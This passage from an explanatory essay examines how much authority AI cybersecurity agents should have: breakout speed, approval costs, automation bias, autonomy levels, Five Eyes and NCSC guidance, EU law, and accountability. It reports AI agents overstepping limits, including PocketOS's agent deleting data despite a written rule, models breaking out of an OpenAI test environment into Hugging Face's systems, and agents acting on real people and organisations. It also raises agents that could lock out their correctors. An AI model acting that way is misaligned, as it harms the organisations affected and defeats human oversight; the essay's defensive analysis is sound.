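Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, examines the speed claim in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) using CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from a first foothold to another machine or a more privileged account. In criminal attacks it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. By comparison, in the 2021 break-in at the supercomputing centre, nearly three and a half hours passed before an analyst cut off the server.

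An analyst can't count on having the full 29-minute average to think, because many attacks are faster and the time has to cover everything from the first alert to containment. MalwareTech says that in many organisations the security operations centre can't isolate a machine itself. It declares an incident, and other departments then discuss what to do, which can take days. If that discussion lasts 30 minutes, even an agent that judges the alert instantly is too late on average. Such an organisation would gain more from deciding in advance who may act than from buying a system that judges alerts faster.

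People disagree about how much of this speed is due to AI. MalwareTech notes that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared, and that in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds. He sees criminals making little use of AI. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, says attackers increasingly use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale. In November 2026, *Cyber chief*, a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Whatever the role of AI, a 27-second breakout is too fast for a person to approve a response in time.

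But a fast response doesn't require a system that learns. MalwareTech estimates that a language model would need 20 seconds to four and a half minutes to process attack data as long as his article, while a fixed rule can isolate a machine almost at once. He recommends fixed rules for alerts that ordinary work rarely sets off, such as an alert that a program is copying stored passwords out of memory. He gives no false-alarm rate for these alerts, so a company should measure its own before relying on them.

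Power grids can need even faster responses. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe a hypothetical compromised substation that software may have to isolate within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading. They call the mismatch between that speed and the pace of human authorisation a "governance latency gap". In their view, people have to exercise their authority beforehand, when they design the system and set its limits. They acknowledge that fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual.

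### How many alarms people can review

The detector in the earlier base-rate example raises about 1,010 alarms a day. If each takes an analyst ten minutes, the work comes to

$$1{,}010 \times 10 \text{ minutes} \approx 168 \text{ hours}$$

or 21 eight-hour shifts. Seven people would have to be on duty at every hour of the day and do nothing else. Alarms would still queue whenever several arrived together, so an alert about a real intruder might wait an hour before anyone opened it.

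This is a good argument against having people read every alarm, but not against having them approve every action, because the number of approvals depends mainly on how good the evidence is. An AI reviewer that performed like the agent in *SIR-Bench* would leave about 276 alarms, or 46 hours of work. Two independent detectors would leave about 11, which one person could check in under two hours.

Acting on all the alarms automatically wouldn't solve the volume problem either, since about 99% of those actions would be wrong.

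An agent also exercises authority when it closes an alarm, though less visibly. An employee who is wrongly locked out will complain, but nobody complains when the agent closes an alarm about a real intruder. A company that lets an agent close alarms without review therefore needs to test it with staged attacks.

### When approval is worth the wait

Whether mistakes cost less than waiting depends on the action, and also on the approver. As in the rule for acting on an alarm, $p$ is the probability that the proposed action is right and $C$ is the harm of a wrong one. Let $D$ be the damage an intruder does while the software waits for an answer, and $k$ the share of wrong proposals that the approver rejects. Leaving aside the approver's wages and any good proposals rejected by mistake, approval is worthwhile when

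$$(1-p)\,k\,C > p\,D$$

Suppose an agent proposes to disable an administrator's account. Waiting 15 minutes for approval costs $20,000 if there is an intruder, and a wrong lockout costs $100,000 because it interrupts an urgent repair. If the approver catches three-quarters of wrong proposals, requiring approval is worthwhile when the agent is right less than 79% of the time, but that threshold falls to 50% if the approver catches only a fifth.

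About 70% of the containment actions in the *OpenSec* test were correct. At that rate, only the careful approver would be worth the delay. The share of correct actions would probably be lower in normal use, where most alerts are false.

Stronger models have appeared since that test, so $p$ may have risen. A narrow rule for an unmistakable sign of attack may already be accurate enough to act alone. There is much less evidence that a general agent is accurate enough to disable any account it chooses.

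### Whether approvers catch mistakes

A person who has to approve each action may simply trust the software, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

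| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, so bad advice may not explain the whole difference. The result is still worrying, because these were trained people who could see the original image. An analyst woken at night may see only a summary written by the agent requesting approval.

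In a 2023 experiment by Lucas Layman and William Roden, participants judged whether simulated security alerts were real. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alerts took 40% longer, and its precision (the share of alerts it judged real that were real) was 47% lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many real attacks they recognised.

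The lower precision doesn't necessarily mean that people became careless. Suppose both groups accept 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. Precision could then be about half as high in the second group, 39% compared with 80% in the first, only because the second group has fewer true alerts. The longer time is harder to explain away, and it matters because approval has to be quick.

*SIR-Bench* cites operational data that look more encouraging, in which experienced analysts reject 70–80% of false alarms. But those analysts know that alarms are often wrong, and they might be less sceptical of a fluent recommendation from an agent that was right the last 50 times.

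A company can measure $k$ for its own staff by planting known wrong proposals in the approval queue and counting how many the approvers accept. If they accept most of them, approval is delaying the response without preventing many mistakes. Showing approvers the raw evidence before the agent's recommendation might help, and so might asking for fewer approvals. The company can test both changes with the same planted proposals.

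### Losing the skill to disagree

People can also lose the skill they need to notice a mistake. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study covered 1,443 patients but wasn't randomised, so changes in workload or in the patients may account for some of the fall.

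Something similar could plausibly happen in a security operations centre. Junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by closing routine alerts. If an agent closes those alerts, a new analyst's first cases may be the difficult ones that the agent passed on. The company also depends on its analysts when the agent fails or its provider has an outage. Nelson and colleagues advise that staff should be able to carry out containment by hand, which requires practice. For instance, one team could work without the agent for a day each month. Comparing that team's results over time would show whether its skills are declining.

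### Three ways to supervise one decision

Suppose an agent detects an administrator's account copying the company's password database at 3 a.m. on a Saturday. An intruder may be using the account, or the administrator may be making an emergency backup before a repair. The analyst on call needs 12 minutes to wake up, read the evidence and decide. If nobody is on call, someone will first review the agent's actions at 9 a.m. on Monday.

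| Oversight | If it is an intruder | If it is the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The intruder has 12 more minutes | The repair continues if the analyst spots the mistake |
| Supervision during it | The agent disables the account at once | The repair stops for 12 minutes if the analyst spots the mistake |
| Audit afterwards | The agent disables the account at once | The repair may stop for 54 hours |

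Audit alone is a poor choice here unless the administrator can reach someone by phone. Supervision looks best, because an intruder with a password database can do a lot in 12 minutes, while most repairs can tolerate an interruption of that length. Approval may be better if the administrator is restoring a hospital's systems.

Supervision only works if the analyst can undo the action. Restoring an administrator's account takes another administrator's account, so an agent that disables them all can lock out the people meant to correct it. The company should keep an emergency account that the agent can't change. It should also limit the number of lockouts, since nobody can supervise 40 in a minute.

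The agent could also start with a milder action, demanding a second proof of identity and ending the account's open sessions while the analyst decides whether to disable the account. This fails if the intruder has also stolen what is needed to give the second proof.

### Granting authority one action at a time

An agent that handles stolen passwords may read logs, lock accounts, email employees and delete messages, so a single setting for the whole agent is too crude. Some security practitioners have adapted the scale used for self-driving cars, which gives five levels of autonomy:

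- **Level 0:** people do all the work.
- **Level 1:** the software advises and people act.
- **Level 2:** the software acts after a person approves.
- **Level 3:** the software acts alone within limits and passes exceptions to a person.
- **Level 4:** the software acts alone and people audit it afterwards.

The step from 2 to 3 matters most, because from there on the software acts without approval. The same scheme sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. "Writing" here means making a change that the software can itself reverse. A company might give its agent these permissions:

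| Action | Class | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Search login records | Read | 4 |
| Disable an ordinary employee's account | Write | 3, up to five an hour |
| Disable an administrator's account | Write | 3 for one account, then 2 |
| Tell customers about a possible theft | Send | 2 |
| Buy extra storage for logs | Spend | 3, up to $200 a day |
| Permanently delete suspicious emails | Delete | 2 |

The class is only a starting point. Disabling an employee's account and disabling an administrator's are both reversible, but the second can affect far more people. The number of accounts also matters, since locking one is routine but locking 500 can close an office. Companies can sometimes make an action safer by redesigning it. If the agent moves suspicious emails to a hidden folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, mistakes are easy to correct and level 3 becomes reasonable.

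Reading changes nothing by itself, but it also calls for some caution because it can expose the agent to hostile text and to credentials such as the PocketOS token. An agent that reads text from outsiders should have less freedom to act.

The software that controls permissions has to enforce these limits. A written rule against destructive commands didn't stop PocketOS's agent. A login system that allows the agent five lockouts an hour will reject the sixth, however the agent interprets its instructions.

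### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

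Under the guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They should rate actions by likely impact and reversibility, and require approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. The guidance's examples include resetting systems and deleting critical records. A person should approve any request to delete logs, because logs are the evidence of what the agent did. Organisations should extend an agent's autonomy in stages and reduce it after failures.

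Most of this is sensible for security agents, but the guidance covers agents in general, and two parts of it fit defence badly. Isolating a server during an attack is not a low-risk task, so a strict reading would rule out much of what companies want these agents to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. That is usually the safe choice, but during a fast attack the delay may give the intruder the time they need. A company could have the agent apply a mild, reversible restriction by default while it waits for an answer.

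In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more positive, writing that agents could greatly strengthen defenders. It still recommended approval points for higher-risk actions and said autonomy should grow only as confidence and assurance grow. It was responding to an OpenAI test in which models without their usual safeguards broke out of the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

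The UK's NCSC issued its own interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links the advice to a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents acting autonomously in ways that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source software project.

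The NCSC wants organisations to first ask how much autonomy an agent needs. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the guidance distinguishes between humans in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, where nobody reviews what the agent does. For higher-risk uses, it recommends human oversight, software-enforced limits and named people responsible for the agent. It also suggests running early trials in office hours, when more people are watching, before letting agents work at night. For a defence agent, this means starting at the time of day when automatic action is least needed.

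Organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program. An intruder who can trigger the shutdown of a security agent removes a defence, so a company should restrict who can stop the agent and have something simpler, such as a playbook, ready to take over.

In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC explained why defenders can't simply copy attackers' use of AI. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* quotes security researcher Halvar Flake, who observed that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker can break things without asking anyone, while a defender has to persuade a system's owner that an action won't harm the business. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the agency has proposed a framework for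 rating the risk of each defensive action, so that organisations can first automate the lowest-risk ones, which often only involve advising a person.

Chismon wants more research on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. For example, before an agent blocks an unused network route, AI might analyse traffic logs to show that no customer depends on it. That would reduce $C$ before anyone decides whether to approve the action.

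### What the law requires

None of this guidance is binding. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires the managers of many important organisations to approve and oversee their security measures, and allows them to be held liable for breaches of its rules. It doesn't require a person to approve each containment action, so managers can choose to automate some, but they remain responsible for that choice.

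The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that covers safety components in electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. But the act's introductory text does not count components used solely for cybersecurity as "safety components". An agent that only defends a power company's network would therefore probably not be classed as high-risk, though one that also helped to operate the grid might be.

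EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Locking an employee out for ten minutes probably doesn't have such an effect, but permanently closing a customer's bank account on suspicion of fraud might, so an agent that can close accounts needs closer legal scrutiny.

### Permission for one version

A company decides how much authority to give a system by looking at how it has behaved, but a system that retrains itself may behave differently next month. Suppose one version of an agent has disabled 600 accounts without a mistake. If the cases are independent, its true error rate is probably below 0.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The agent retrains that night, and the new version makes 20 correct decisions the next day. Those decisions alone are consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. If the agent retrains every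 night, each version has at most one day's record.

The old version's record still has some value, because most updates change little. But an update can change the most important decisions without changing average performance much, as happens with backdoors. Checking each new model before it replaces the old one helps if the check covers actions as well as detection, because a new version can detect attacks just as well as the old one but lock accounts more readily.

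One test that takes little work is to run both versions on last month's cases without letting the new one act. If they disagree on 12 of 2,000 cases, a person can examine all 12 in an afternoon. The test misses mistakes that both versions share and kinds of attack that didn't occur last month, so the company should add staged attacks and some harmless cases that look like attacks, such as the administrator's emergency backup. Until the new version passes, it can run at level 2 while the old one keeps its authority.

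Permission should therefore state what it covers, which for a language-model agent means the model, its instructions, its saved notes and the tools it can use. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before replacing the model. An expiry date helps guard against changes that nobody noticed, including changes in the company's own network. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC likewise wants organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate.

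Daily retraining makes all this expensive. A company can reduce the cost by separating learning from authority, so that the detector retrains every night but fixed rules decide what action each score triggers. A badly trained detector could still produce false scores, but it couldn't take a new kind of action or exceed the hourly limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise that agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

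### Who answers for a wrong action

*Human in the loop (HITL)*, an article from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), gives accountability as the reason for human approval. If an AI system makes a wrong decision, someone must be responsible. But an approver who has ten seconds and a summary written by the agent has little control over the decision. Blaming that person would be unfair and would leave the flawed approval process in place.

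Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that when no one approves a system's actions, responsibility spreads across designers, operators, vendors and owners. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, the founder, the hosting provider and the suppliers of the agent and the model could each point to a failure by someone else.

The NCSC holds that people remain responsible for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they give it, the safeguards around it and the consequences, as Security.NL's *Brits NCSC* reports. Before an agent touches real systems, an organisation should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

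The manager who allowed the agent to disable accounts like the administrator's without approval should answer for that choice. If an engineer accidentally set the limit at 50 accounts instead of one, the engineer made the mistake, but the manager should have had someone test the setting. If the vendor replaced the model without notice, the vendor should bear some of the cost, though whether it does depends on the contract and the law. An analyst on call should answer for ignoring a clear warning, but not for missing something the screen didn't show.

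Assigning responsibility this way requires records of which version acted, what evidence it had, which permission it used and who granted that permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping agents from writing to the logs, so that neither a faulty agent nor an intruder controlling it can alter them.
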